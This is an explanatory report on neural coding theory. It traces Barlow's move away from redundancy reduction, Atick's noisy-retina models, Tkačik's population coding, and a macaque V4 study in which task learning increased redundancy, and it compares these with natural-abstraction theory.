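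Oriented filters also did worse than principal component analysis, an older method based on pairwise correlations, at reconstructing images from a limited amount of information. A two-parameter model that ignores the shapes of the filters described the image patches better than the model behind the oriented filters. Eichhorn and colleagues concluded that orientation selectivity is unlikely to be critical for reducing redundancy, even if the code is nonlinear. Their results are about photographs and do not measure redundancy among V1 neurons, but they weaken the argument from resemblance, because a brain that only needed to cut redundancy would gain very little from simple cells.

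Zhaoping (2014), in *V1 and information coding*, explains why V1 might not be removing redundancy at all. Most of the redundancy in visual input is pairwise, and the retina removes much of it. The remaining higher-order redundancy, which involves relations among three or more points, is smaller but contains much of the useful information about objects. V1 also has many more neurons than it would need just to represent its input. Zhaoping therefore argues that V1 is unlikely to be devoted to removing this redundancy and must have some other important function.

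This fits Simoncelli and Olshausen's two pictures, of which only the whitened photograph had visible edges. Nearby points tend to have similar brightness in almost any scene, so that similarity does little to distinguish a dog from a tree. The relations among the points along an outline distinguish them much better. If Zhaoping is right, the retina can remove most of the redundancy in an image and still leave much of the redundancy that a concept of an object depends on.

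It is still unclear how much of the redundancy is pairwise. Graham and Field cite an estimate that pairwise correlations account for only about 40% of the redundancy in small patches, while Zhaoping holds that they account for most of it. The 3% result doesn't settle the disagreement, because it shows only how much more redundancy linear filters can remove. There could still be a lot of higher-order redundancy that no linear filter can remove, and the success of the two-parameter model suggests that there is some.

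Some of the information about objects lies in pairwise rather than higher-order redundancy. Any two patches of the frame on Wentworth and Lorell's bicycle are the same colour, so comparing just two can reveal it. Whitening weakens such shared signals, so the colour could be lost if the neurons were noisy enough.

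## What did Barlow give up in 2001, and what did he keep?

In 2001, Barlow revisited the hypothesis he had published forty years earlier. He still thought he and Attneave had been right to draw attention to redundancy, but he no longer thought the brain's aim was to reduce it. An engineer needs compression to send a message through a narrow channel, but a brain also has to learn from its messages and act on them. Barlow now argued that the best code depends enormously on what the information is for.

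Barlow changed his mind because the visual cortex has far more neurons than a compressed signal would need, and because a compressed signal makes it hard to learn how often things happen.

### A billion neurons for two million fibres

The two human optic nerves together contain just over 2 million fibres, and Barlow put the number of neurons in V1 at about a billion. Later anatomy supports the order of magnitude. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* gives 222 neurons per minicolumn (a narrow column of cells) in human V1, and more than two million minicolumns in the V1 of large primates, which implies at least 440 million neurons. Information cannot increase on its way to the cortex, so if V1 has more capacity than the optic nerves, a larger share of that capacity must go unused, and Shannon redundancy must rise.

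Barlow had hoped to avoid this conclusion. By his 1961 formula, a neuron that rarely fires has little capacity, so a billion nearly silent neurons might have no more capacity than two million active fibres. If each optic nerve fibre fires 10 times a second, and an interval lasts a hundredth of a second, each fibre has a capacity of about 47 bits per second, and the two nerves together have about 94 million. A billion neurons would match this if each fired about once every 2¾ minutes. But estimates of cortical firing rates rose as researchers began to record from unanaesthetised animals. Barlow thought it just possible that the cortex has a large reserve of neurons that hardly ever fire, but he knew of no convincing evidence for one.

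So he had already considered a strong form of the reply that each cortical neuron might have less capacity, and had reluctantly dropped it. Simoncelli adds that cortical neurons change their responses over time in complex ways, which may let them encode information over longer periods. V1 could then use some of the extra capacity to represent part of what reached the eye earlier.

The anatomical argument is also weaker than it looks, because the number of neurons in V1 bears on its capacity and not on whether the neurons are independent. A billion independent neurons that were each silent most of the time would have high Shannon redundancy but no total correlation. Recordings are therefore needed to show whether V1's neurons repeat one another, even if counting them can suggest that V1 does not compress its input.

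Barlow even had doubts about compression in the retina. Most mammals have far more photoreceptors than optic nerve fibres, but photoreceptors are much slower than the fibres, and in moderate or bright light only a small proportion of them are within their working range. The fall in capacity from photoreceptors to optic nerve may therefore be smaller than the fall in numbers.

### Why compressed codes are bad for counting

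To learn whether a sound predicts food, an animal has to compare how often the two occur together with how often they would coincide by chance. If one neuron fires only for that sound, its connections can record the count. A compressed code usually has no such neuron. ASCII, a standard computer code for text, represents each character with seven binary digits, and none of them is on only for the letter *e*.

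Gardner-Medwin and Barlow calculated how much this matters in *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations* (2001). They measured the statistical efficiency of a count, which is the lowest possible variance of the estimate divided by its actual variance. At 50% efficiency, an animal needs twice as much data to reach the same reliability as at 100%.

Counting is less efficient with a compressed code because several kinds of event share each digit. Suppose eight kinds of event each happen about 100 times in some period, independently and at random, so that each count has a variance of 100. A neuron that responds to only one kind counts it with 100% efficiency. A compressed code labels the eight kinds with three binary digits, and the animal wants to count the kind labelled 111. The first digit is also on for three other kinds, so it comes on about 400 times, including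 about 300 times for those other kinds. The animal can subtract 300, but the actual number of other events varies, so the estimate has a variance of 400. Averaging the counts from all three digits reduces the variance to 267, which is an efficiency of 37.5%. With 1,024 kinds of event and ten digits, even the best weighted sum has an efficiency of only about 1%, so the animal would need roughly a hundred times as much experience to count as accurately. It could add a neuron that fires only when all ten digits are on, but that would make the code less compressed.

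Barlow had described the general rule in his opening chapter for Koch and Davis's *Large-Scale Neuronal Theories of the Brain* (1994). The efficiency of counting an event X depends approximately on

Γ = αpZ / ā,

where Z is the number of neurons, p is the probability of X, α is the share of the neurons that X activates, and ā is the average share active. Efficiency is about 50% when Γ is 1, and reaches 90% or more when Γ is between 10 and 100. If there are R equally common events and each activates the same share of neurons, then p = 1/R and α = ā, so Γ = Z/R. Counting R events with 50% efficiency therefore takes about R neurons, although log₂ R neurons would be enough to give each event its own label. For 1,000 events, that means about 1,000 neurons instead of 10.

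Gardner-Medwin and Barlow also modelled learning in the connections between neurons. In that model, the number of events an animal can count with 50% efficiency is 0.1 to 0.25 times the number of connections. A thousand neurons that all connect to one another have about a million connections, so they could count at least 100,000 kinds of event. This is a big improvement, but still tiny compared with the 2^1,000 labels that the same neurons could provide.

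Barlow and Gardner-Medwin (2000) acknowledge in *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* that codes sharing neurons between events are more versatile. Ten neurons can form 45 pairs. If two neurons are active on average, an animal could count any pair that occurs 10% of the time with about 50% efficiency, without knowing in advance which pair would matter. It could not count all 45 pairs this well at once, because they cannot all be that common.

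It is harder to learn what rare combinations predict. Barlow took the example of a yellow Volkswagen from a psychologist named Harris. If a brain has neurons for yellow things and for Volkswagens but none for the combination, rewards that happen to accompany bananas or blue Volkswagens will obscure any link between yellow Volkswagens and reward. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow concluded that rare but important events need to activate more neurons than common or unimportant ones. Barlow's 1961 rule also gave rare inputs the most impulses, but its purpose was to save impulses on common inputs.

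### Redundancy as knowledge

Barlow kept the idea that redundancy is worth finding. He distinguished the reversible coding he had proposed from selective coding, which discards some information for good. He objected that people confused the two when they described efficient coding, as they often did, as stripping away redundancy to leave the biologically important information. Real senses do both kinds of coding, so nobody could fully reconstruct the input from their output.

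Barlow made a similar point about the retina, where inhibition between neighbouring cells removes coarse patterns from the signals of some fibres, but other fibres often still carry those patterns. If a separate pathway also carries the colour of a bicycle's frame, that colour can survive whitening.

In 1989 Barlow had already traced the brain's models of the world to redundancy. His chapter in Koch and Davis divides sensory data into *information*, which is unpredictable, and *knowledge*, which is the structure that information theory classes as redundancy. He illustrated this with 200 randomly placed dots, shown once alone and once with a mirror image of each dot added. All the information is in the positions of the original dots, but viewers notice the symmetry. In 2001 he wrote that an animal's genes can convey some knowledge of such regularities, and that redundancy is the main source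 of what it learns from experience.

On this view, redundancy depends on the animal as well as on the world. Shannon assumed that the statistics of the messages were known and fixed, but an animal has to learn them. Barlow argued that a regularity becomes redundant for an animal only once the animal can use it to make predictions. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee of translation has a related limit, since it covers only agents whose predictions already agree.

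### Making hidden redundancy manifest

Barlow now proposed that sensory coding should turn hidden redundancy into manifest redundancy instead of reducing the total. The two-pixel code with a "differs" signal does this, because it leaves Shannon redundancy unchanged, but anyone monitoring the "differs" line can see how rarely it is on.

This led Barlow to reinterpret his economy of impulses. He had proposed it as a way to reduce redundancy, but now thought it might be better seen as a way to put redundancy into a standard form that is visible wherever a neuron's activity is. Economy also makes each impulse more informative. A neuron that is active 1% of the time provides about 6.6 bits when it becomes active. Barlow compared this to a fork in the road, where an animal in a hurry needs a simple sign to food or safety, not all the evidence behind it. He also noted that impulses use a lot of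 energy, which is a separate reason to economise on them.

If all the redundancy is manifest, the neurons are independent and the code is factorial, so Barlow kept independence as an ideal. But this ideal conflicts with his argument about counting. The best code for counting eight kinds of event has eight neurons, with exactly one active at a time. These neurons are not independent, because when one is active the others must be silent. If the events are equally common, the total correlation is 1.35 bits, while the three-digit code has none. Barlow recognized that negative correlations between neurons can make counting more efficient even though they increase redundancy. He therefore doubted that Shannon's measure was the right one for the brain, and suggested that codes may need to reduce the overlap between the sets of neurons that different events activate.

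### Suspicious coincidences

Barlow had an earlier idea about which combinations of features deserve their own neurons. He called them *suspicious coincidences*, and his chapter in Koch and Davis traces the term to work from 1984 and 1985. Two features A and B form a suspicious coincidence if they occur together much more often than they would by chance, so that the ratio

r = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

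is well above 1. The average of log₂ r over all four combinations of presence and absence is the mutual information between the features. A suspicious coincidence is therefore a piece of input redundancy that an animal can look for locally.

Barlow and Tolhurst tested the idea on edges, which neurons in V1 respond to. They whitened 15 images to remove the pairwise correlations, then summed the values of nine pixels at a time. If edges are suspicious coincidences, nine pixels in a line should produce extreme sums more often than nine random ones. They measured this with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. It averaged 15.8 for pixels in a line and 1.0 for random pixels. In the image they showed, the extreme sums occurred at the borders of objects.

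Adding nine independent values divides their excess kurtosis by nine. Single pixels had an excess kurtosis of 8.8, so independence predicts about 1, which is almost exactly the random result. Three-by-three squares also had a high excess kurtosis, 7.3, so lines are not the only suspicious coincidences in these images. Barlow admitted that he and Tolhurst did not understand why squares and single pixels had so many extreme values.

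The ratio r does not fully determine which features belong together. Two features that each appear in 10% of scenes, always together, have a ratio of 10. Two features that each appear in 5% of scenes, and together in half of those, also have a ratio of 10. The presence of the pair is an exact redund only in the first case, where either feature alone is enough to tell whether both are present.

People seem to be sensitive to this difference. In *Probabilistic principles in unsupervised learning of visual structure*, Edelman, Hiles and colleagues showed groups of Chinese characters to people who did not know the script. Before and after this exposure, they timed how quickly people could tell whether a group contained a particular character or pair. In one experiment, with 14 people, r was the same for every pair, but only some pairs were perfectly predictive of each other. People's times improved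 much more for those pairs. A larger experiment with 81 people varied both properties and found that both mattered, but they interacted in a way the researchers could not explain. Barlow's ratio and mutual predictability, which is closer to the redund condition, therefore each capture part of what makes people treat two shapes as one object.

### Neurons as estimates of probability

By 2001 Barlow thought that neuroscientists should stop regarding perceptions as transformed copies of physical stimuli and start regarding them as estimates of how probable various hypotheses about the world are. His reason was that an animal needs those probabilities to choose an action.

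He acknowledged that the idea was not new and cited the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz as well as his own earlier work. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, had suggested that a neuron's response indicates the degree of certainty that the feature it detects is present. For a cell that detects an increase in light, he calculated the probability p of absorbing at least that much light by chance if the average level had not changed, and used −log p as the measure of certainty. If a cell normally absorbs 10 quanta of light in a given time, it will absorb 20 or more by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If it normally absorbs 1,000, it will absorb 1,010 or more about 38% of the time. Ten extra quanta are therefore strong evidence of an increase in dim light and almost none in bright light. Responses that Barlow and Levick recorded from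 cat ganglion cells had some of the predicted features, but levelled off at about 100 impulses per second.

To combine such estimates, a brain has to know how its pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Barlow warned that ignoring hidden redundancy could lead to catastrophic errors. Suppose a rustle is nine times as likely when a predator is near, and three neurons respond to it. An animal that starts with even odds and treats the three responses as independent evidence will multiply the three factors and put the odds of a predator at 729 to 1. If all three neurons copy the same signal, the correct odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying is correct only if the responses are independent of one another both when a predator is near and when none is. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the predator's presence has to be a mediator.

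### Which hidden factor?

Barlow came closest to natural-abstraction theory when he compared his revised aim to statistical methods for finding hidden factors behind data. Factor analysis explains people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities, and latent structure analysis explains their answers to surveys by underlying attitudes. In the standard versions of both, the observed variables are independent given the hidden ones, so the hidden variables are mediators.

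But he didn't say which hidden factors a brain should choose. His list also includes principal component analysis, which for the two neighbouring receptors would pick out their sum and their difference. The difference mostly reflects what the receptors do not share. A latent is a redund if it can be recovered from each observed variable, and none of the methods on his list requires this.

The need to count can sometimes favour one factor over another. In the three-word example, an animal could learn how often the topic is tools by monitoring unit T alone. In the scrambled code, M and the first word's bit are each on half the time however common tools are, so the animal couldn't work out that frequency from any weighted sum of the units' separate counts. But M would be the better unit for an animal that needed to know how often the first word was *dog* or *hammer*.

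Barlow would have accepted this dependence on the animal's needs. He thought overlap between two inputs does no harm when the animal doesn't need to distinguish them. In *The exploitation of regularities in the environment by the brain*, he argued that internalising a regularity is not enough, because the animal also has to gain some advantage from it (Barlow, 2001). Wentworth and Lorell's conditions favour T over M whatever the animal needs, because every word reveals T but only the first reveals M.

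## When does a good neural code keep or add redundancy?

Barlow came to value redundancy because an animal has to learn from its sensory messages. Noise is another reason for a brain to keep some redundancy. The whitening calculation for two receptors left out noise, but real signals fluctuate, partly because light arrives in separate quanta. These fluctuations are larger relative to the signal in dim light. A receptor that catches 10,000 quanta on average will typically be off by about 100, or 1%, while one that catches 100 will be off by about 10, or 10%.

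### Two noisy receptors

In the earlier example, the receptors' scaled sum had a variance of 1.9 and their scaled difference 0.1. If each receptor also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1, the scaled sum and difference each have that same noise variance. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 19 for the sum but only 1 for the difference.

Full whitening amplifies the difference until it varies as much as the sum. Half of the difference's variance is noise, so whitening raises noise from 9% of the total variance to 27.5%. This step is reversible, so it loses no information. The loss comes later, when cells with limited range and their own noise transmit the result, because receptor noise takes up range that the signal could have used. Atick adds that redundancy is what distinguishes signal from noise. Whatever is common to the two receptors is probably signal, but once whitening has given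 the sum and the difference equal power, their statistics no longer indicate which is more reliable.

Atick's model of the retina therefore smooths the image before whitening it. Let S(f) be the power of the image at spatial frequency f, N(f) the power of the noise that arrives with it, and M(f) the gain of the smoothing stage, which includes the blur of the eye's optics. Let N₀(f) be the power of the noise that the retina adds between the two stages. The whitening gain K(f) then minimises

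E = ∫ K(f)² [M(f)²(S(f) + N(f)) + N₀(f)] df − λ ∫ log K(f)² df.

This is the noise-free formula with S(f) replaced by everything that reaches the whitening stage. Solving it in the same way and multiplying by M(f) gives the gain of the whole retina:

M(f)K(f) = √λ M(f) / √[M(f)²(S(f) + N(f)) + N₀(f)].

Where both kinds of noise are negligible, M(f) cancels and the gain is √(λ/S(f)), as before. Where the smoothed input is weak compared with N₀(f), the gain is roughly proportional to M(f), so the retina only smooths the input.

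Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, treated noise more generally. Their theory is equivalent to Barlow's hypothesis when there is no noise, but leads to very different strategies when there is. To illustrate the change with the two receptors, suppose that two output cells have equal variance, that each adds noise with a variance of 1, and that the receptors can contribute a variance of 10 to each cell. The table, calculated for this report, gives the linear code that keeps the most information about the light.

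| Noise variance in each receptor | Gain of the difference relative to the sum | Weight of the neighbour relative to a cell's own receptor | Correlation between receptors | Correlation between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | −0.63 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | −0.24 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.7 | +0.17 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Without noise, the best code is the whitening code, and each cell receives strong inhibition from its neighbour's receptor. With a little noise, the inhibition weakens and the code removes only some of the correlation. With a lot of noise, the inhibition turns into excitation. Each cell then averages the two receptors, and the outputs are more correlated than the inputs, so the best code adds redundancy. The cells could avoid this by carrying the sum and the difference separately, but one cell would then need about five times the variance of the other.

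Real retinas change in the same direction. Atick reproduces measurements from cats and macaques at a series of light levels, each a tenth of the one before. In bright light, sensitivity is highest for patterns of intermediate fineness. As the light fades, this peak disappears and the retina mainly passes coarse patterns. The measurements agree with Atick and Redlich's 1990 theory at every signal-to-noise ratio.

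In their later paper, Atick and Redlich assumed that quantum noise dominates and predicted how human sensitivity to contrast should depend on the light level. Sensitivity should stay about the same for coarse patterns (Weber's law) and grow with the square root of the light level for fine ones (the De Vries–Rose law). Predicting sensitivity across pattern sizes and light levels is a harder test than predicting whitening in bright light, where many codes do equally well.

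Redundancy reduction is therefore a special case of efficient coding. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) states that, in general, perfect decorrelation is no longer optimal once neurons are noisy, but that finding the best strategies for all noisy, nonlinear codes remains a challenge.

### Groups of unreliable neurons

Atick's model has smooth signals, whereas neurons fire or stay silent. Tkačik, Prentice and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal population coding by noisy spiking neurons*, asked how such neurons should influence one another to carry as much information as possible. In their model, the response σᵢ of neuron i is +1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't. The probability of a joint response to the inputs h is

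P(σ | h) ∝ exp{β[Σ(bᵢ + hᵢ)σᵢ + ΣJᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ]},

where the second sum counts each pair of neurons once. The constant bᵢ is a neuron's own tendency to fire, and Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between two neurons, which makes them respond alike if it is positive and differently if it is negative. The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the neurons respond at random, and when β is very large they follow their inputs exactly.

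Suppose two neurons always receive the same input, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and neither is biased toward either value. At β = 0.5, each neuron alone matches the input 73% of the time. Without coupling, the two disagree 39% of the time, and their responses then give no information about the input, so the pair carries 0.29 bits on average. With very strong positive coupling, they always agree, match the input 88% of the time, and carry 0.47 bits, although each is a copy of the other. At β = 2, where each neuron alone already matches the input 98% of the time, the same coupling adds only about 0.04 bits.

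Tkačik and colleagues varied the correlation between the inputs and found the best coupling between the neurons in each case. When the neurons were unreliable, the best coupling had the same sign as the correlation, so it made the responses more redundant. When the neurons were reliable and the inputs were continuous, it had the opposite sign and removed correlation. Neurons that only fire or stay silent can't carry everything in a continuous signal, so redundancy would waste capacity. When the inputs had only two values, two reliable neurons could carry all of the information, so it was best to leave them uncoupled. In groups of ten neurons with continuous inputs, the best couplings nearly doubled the information when reliability was low but added only about 10% when it was high.

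Redundancy can protect a message without making it readable from any one part. Engineers often add a check digit, such as the exclusive-or of two independent fair digits, which reveals nothing about either digit alone. Tkačik and colleagues' networks instead sorted similar inputs into a small number of stable firing patterns. When the neurons were unreliable, most of the information was in which pattern the network was near, so an observer could recover most of it from a few of the ten neurons. This may be partly because the model includes only couplings between pairs of neurons. Tkačik and colleagues note that more complex couplings might allow codes that can be read only from all the neurons together.

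The model neurons in Tkačik and colleagues' study also fired about half the time, which would take more energy than a brain has. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, cite one estimate that the brain's energy supply allows at most 15% of neurons to be active at once, and another that puts the limit well under 1%. Tkačik and colleagues expected that limiting firing would not qualitatively change their conclusions about coupling.

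Couplings of this kind create noise correlations because the neurons influence each other's errors. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) explains that the best noise correlations have the opposite sign to the correlations the stimulus causes when the signal is strong compared with the noise, and the same sign when it is weak. In the paper's theory, which recordings from the retina supported, strong correlations can help even when their sign is not the best one, so learning does not always need to remove noise correlations.

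### Measuring redundancy during learning

Neuroscientists had nevertheless tended to expect that learning a visual task would make neurons less redundant. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, tested this in V4, an area of visual cortex a few stages beyond V1. Their measure uses linear Fisher information, which describes how precisely a weighted sum of neural responses can estimate a small change in the stimulus. If f′ lists how much each neuron's average response changes per unit of stimulus, and C is the covariance matrix of the responses when the stimulus is fixed, then

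I_real = f′ᵀC⁻¹f′.

The inverse of this number is the lowest variance an unbiased estimate of that kind can have. Liu and colleagues also calculated what the information would be if the neurons' noise were independent. Shuffling the trials separately for each neuron has this effect, because it destroys the correlations and leaves each neuron's own statistics alone. The result is the sum of the neurons' separate information:

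I_shuffle = Σf′ᵢ²/σᵢ²,

where σᵢ² is the noise variance of neuron i. Redundancy is the difference, I_shuffle − I_real.

Two neurons each have a noise variance of 1 and a response that rises by 1 per unit of stimulus. Each carries 1 unit of information alone, for a sum of 2. If their noise has a correlation of 0.5, together they carry only 1.33, so a third of the sum is redundant. If the second neuron's response falls by 1 instead, the same noise correlation raises the total to 4, because subtracting one response from the other cancels the shared noise, and redundancy is −2. The average noise correlation in a group of neurons therefore doesn't determine how redundant the group is.

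This measure, like Nirenberg and colleagues' analysis of the retina, covers only noise correlations and leaves out the information neurons share because their tuning is similar. A value of zero means only that shared noise does not limit how well a reader of the neural code can discriminate the stimulus.

### Two monkeys, four tasks

Liu and colleagues trained two macaques, R and G, on two tasks each. The stimulus was a 1.6-second film of visual noise, filtered so that one orientation was slightly stronger than the rest. In the cardinal task, the monkey judged whether that orientation was closer to 0° or 90°, and in the oblique task, whether it was closer to 45° or 135°. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Over weeks of training, they recorded from V4 through 96 implanted electrodes. A typical session yielded about 34 usable units in monkey R and 83 in monkey G, where a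 unit is either one neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate.

The learning index combines how closely a monkey's strategy matched the ideal one with how strongly the stimulus determined its choices. The table gives the rank correlations between this index and the neural measures, which were calculated from the same number of units in every session of a task.

| Monkey and task | Redundancy during the task | Redundancy during passive viewing | Sum of the units' separate information | Information in the group |
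|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, cardinal | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| R, oblique | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| G, oblique | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| G, cardinal | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Redundancy started near zero in all four cases and rose as the monkeys improved, until about half of each neuron's information was shared with other recorded neurons. The group's total information also rose in three of the four cases, and individual neurons became more informative in all four. The redundant share of the information rose too, so the increase in information alone does not explain the increase in redundancy.

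At the end of most sessions, the monkeys also watched similar stimuli without having to judge them. In three of the four cases, redundancy during passive viewing had almost no relation to learning, and late in training it was lower than during the task. Both sets of recordings came from the same neurons on the same day, so permanent changes in the wiring from the eye to V4 cannot easily explain the difference. The exception was monkey R's oblique task, where redundancy also rose during passive viewing.

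### A shared belief

Liu and colleagues explain these results with a theory they call generative inference, which develops Helmholtz's idea of perception as unconscious inference. On this view, a V4 neuron represents a belief about a feature at one place in the scene. The belief combines evidence from the eye with a prior expectation, which other parts of the brain can supply. In the monkeys' tasks, the orientation at one place and moment predicted the orientation everywhere else in the film. Once a monkey had learned this, an area involved in the decision could pool the evidence from all the neurons and send the result back to each one.

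A simplified example shows how this kind of feedback affects information. Suppose 100 neurons each have an independent estimate of the orientation signal, with a noise variance of 1. Feedback then moves each estimate halfway toward the average of all 100. The table gives the Fisher information, calculated from the definitions above.

| Neurons read | Before feedback | After feedback | After feedback, if the noise were independent |
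|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 388 |

Feedback cannot create information about the stimulus, so the group as a whole gains none. But a single neuron becomes almost four times as informative, and a reader's estimate from two or three neurons improves by nearly as much. A sample of ten becomes three times as informative and 21% redundant. A reader that treated those ten as independent would make a mild version of the error Barlow warned about.

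Electrodes reach only a small sample of V4, so the recordings correspond to the middle row. Liu and colleagues' simulation of 256 neurons gave similar results, except that the whole group lost some information. For an area that reads only some of the neurons, the benefit outweighed this loss. The theory also offers an answer to the old puzzle of why single sensory neurons often seem to carry about as much information as the animal's decisions reflect. Each neuron may carry some of the same information as the others.

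The theory also predicts that within a single trial, evidence from early in the film spreads among the neurons, so redundancy should rise over the 1.6 seconds. After training, it did in three of the four cases. In the fourth, monkey R's cardinal task, redundancy was already high in the first 200 milliseconds, and a finer analysis found a rise over the first 450 milliseconds.

### Conflict with earlier findings

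In 2009 Cohen and Maunsell reported that attention improves performance mainly by reducing correlations between neurons, and Mitchell and colleagues found that attention reduces shared fluctuations in V4. In 2011 Gu and colleagues found lower correlations after monkeys had trained on a perceptual task, and in 2018 Ni and colleagues found that average noise correlations fell during learning. The usual interpretation was that the brain improves its code by suppressing shared noise, which fits Barlow's 1961 hypothesis.

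Liu and colleagues accept the earlier measurements but dispute this interpretation. Studies of learning had mostly reported average correlations, which can fall while redundancy rises. As monkey R learned the cardinal task, the average correlation fell, as in Ni and colleagues' study, but redundancy rose. The average correlation rose in monkey G's oblique task and showed no clear trend in the other two cases.

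The result counts against one natural extension of efficient coding, because if the brain had adapted to the task by removing whatever was predictable in the film, learning should have made V4 less redundant. But it doesn't show that redundancy is useful in itself. Liu and colleagues regard it as a side effect of spreading information across neurons, though they allow that it might make signals easier to read or speed up learning. Tkačik and colleagues' model could also produce more redundancy in unreliable neurons exposed to strongly correlated inputs. But a slow adjustment to those inputs should have persisted during passive viewing, and in three cases it didn't.

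The experiment has other limits. It involved only two animals, and the researchers trained each one to perform its first task consistently before implanting the electrodes, so the recordings of that task don't begin with a complete novice. Monkey G seems to have treated the oblique task as detecting 135° instead of comparing two orientations. The researchers did not block feedback to V4, and connections within V4 might spread information in a similar way. The simplest version of the theory predicts that the neurons most sensitive to the task should become the most redundant. Liu and colleagues found this when they measured sensitivity during the task, but saw little difference when they measured it during passive viewing. Their simulation could reproduce this discrepancy by assuming the monkey had learned a version of the task that was off by 20°.

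However, the main correlation persisted after controlling for eye movements, and it remained significant in all four cases when only well-isolated single neurons were analyzed. The evidence that redundancy rose is therefore stronger than the evidence that feedback caused the increase.

### Is a widely shared signal a redund?

A variable that a reader can recover from a few neurons resembles a redund, which can be recovered from any one part. In the example with 100 neurons, the typical error in guessing the group's average from a single neuron falls from about 1 to about 0.5 after feedback. With strong enough feedback, the average would come arbitrarily close to being a redund over the neurons.

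But information can often be read from a few neurons, for several reasons. Li and colleagues estimated that 174 of 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus are enough to halve the uncertainty about the mouse's position on a circular track. In all the populations they studied, uncertainty fell roughly exponentially as they added neurons. Theory predicts this whenever neurons respond differently to different stimuli and are independent given the stimulus, whatever the stimulus is.

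Natural-abstraction theory also concerns redunds over parts of the world, not over neurons. A brain could copy an arbitrary variable into a thousand neurons without making it a good concept. The V4 neurons may also share the monkey's mistakes. If the monkey wrongly believes that the film is vertical, feedback will push many neurons towards vertical at once. The neurons then remain correlated even when the film's actual orientation is fixed, so that orientation is not a mediator between them.

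In this experiment, many parts of the film carried the variable that spread through V4, by design. The result therefore fits the idea that brains spread information that is redundant in the world, but it also fits the simpler idea that brains spread whatever information a task requires. The passive-viewing result favours the simpler idea, because the orientation was just as redundant in the film when the monkeys had no decision to make.

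A better test would use a variable that no single part of the stimulus reveals. Monkeys could judge whether two patches have the same orientation, with each patch equally likely to have either of two orientations, so that one patch alone would give no information about the answer. If neurons that each respond to one patch came to share information about the answer as widely as they did about the film's orientation, redundancy in V4 would be a poor guide to redundancy in the world. If they shared it much less, that would suggest a real connection between a belief spread across neurons and a redund.

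## Where do the two theories still give different advice?

Efficient coding and natural abstraction can differ on what to keep only when a system can't store everything it senses. If it can, a reversible code can keep every concept along with all the details.

### Details found in only one place

If two copies of a letter have separate coffee stains, the natural latent over the copies is only the text. A reversible code would keep the stains too.

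In the three-word example, the best code has one binary digit for the topic, T, and one for each word, B₁, B₂ and B₃. Suppose that tools come up only 10% of the time, and that the system can store only one binary digit. The topic's bias helps a minimum-entropy code to isolate it, but also means that T carries only 0.47 bits of information, while each word's digit carries a full bit. A system that stored as much information as possible about the three words would therefore keep a detail such as B₁ and drop the topic, even though every word reveals the topic and only the first reveals B₁.

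Counting correct guesses gives the same result in this case. Someone who knows only T can guess 1.5 of the three words on average, while someone who knows only B₁ can guess 1.8, because guessing animals is usually right. If the two topics are equally common, though, T still allows 1.5 correct guesses and B₁ only 1. A code designed to reproduce its input may therefore keep either the shared information or the local detail, depending on how often different inputs occur and what counts as an error. The conditions for a natural latent favour T in both cases.

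Rate–distortion theory, Shannon's theory of lossy compression, needs a measure of error to determine which code is best. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that choosing this measure arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features matter. A transcript of speech preserves all the words with far less information than the sound wave, but it is useless for recognising the speaker. Simoncelli considers it both an advantage and a limitation that efficient coding doesn't specify how an animal will use the information. The theory needs no assumptions about the animal's task, but tasks clearly matter to vision. *Bayesian efficient coding* sets out a more general version in which the theorist can choose the measure of loss.

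### Predictable signals

Predictive coding is a form of efficient coding in which a system predicts each signal and transmits only the error. The inhibition that Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs studied in flies does this by subtracting the value predicted from neighbouring receptors. *Optimal prediction and natural scene statistics in the retina* (Salisbury and Palmer, 2015) describes Rao and Ballard's 1999 version, in which higher brain areas model the input and use feedback to suppress responses to predictable events. Predictive coding looks like the clearest case of conflict between the theories, because it removes what is predictable, while concepts consist of information that helps to predict one part of the world from another.

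Price and Gavornik (2022), in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, use a sequence of the letters A, B, C and D as an example. Each letter is followed by the next one in the cycle 70% of the time, and by each of the other three possibilities 10% of the time. All four letters are equally common, so a code that ignores their order needs 2 bits per letter. A predictive code uses a single 0 for the expected letter and two or three digits for the others, which averages 1.5 bits per letter, close to the minimum of 1.36. But a 0 means only "as expected", so the receiver has to know the previous letter and have a table of which letter usually follows which.

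That table is a good candidate for a concept. Anyone could learn it from any long stretch of the sequence, and to someone who knows it, one stretch gives almost no further information about a distant one. The table is therefore an approximate natural latent over long stretches. The code can omit the regularity from its messages only because the sender and receiver have both stored it.

A fixed rule needs to be stored only once, but the state of the world keeps changing. Suppose an eye sees a lamp and a coin. The lamp is on half the time, and 90% of the time it is in the same state as a moment earlier. Someone tosses the coin again at every moment. The eye can send one binary signal per moment. The table compares three choices for that signal, using values calculated from the definitions.

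| Signal sent at each moment | New information for a receiver who remembers all earlier signals | Information about the next moment from this signal alone |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | 1 bit | 0 |
| The lamp | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Whether the lamp has changed | 0.47 bits | 0 |

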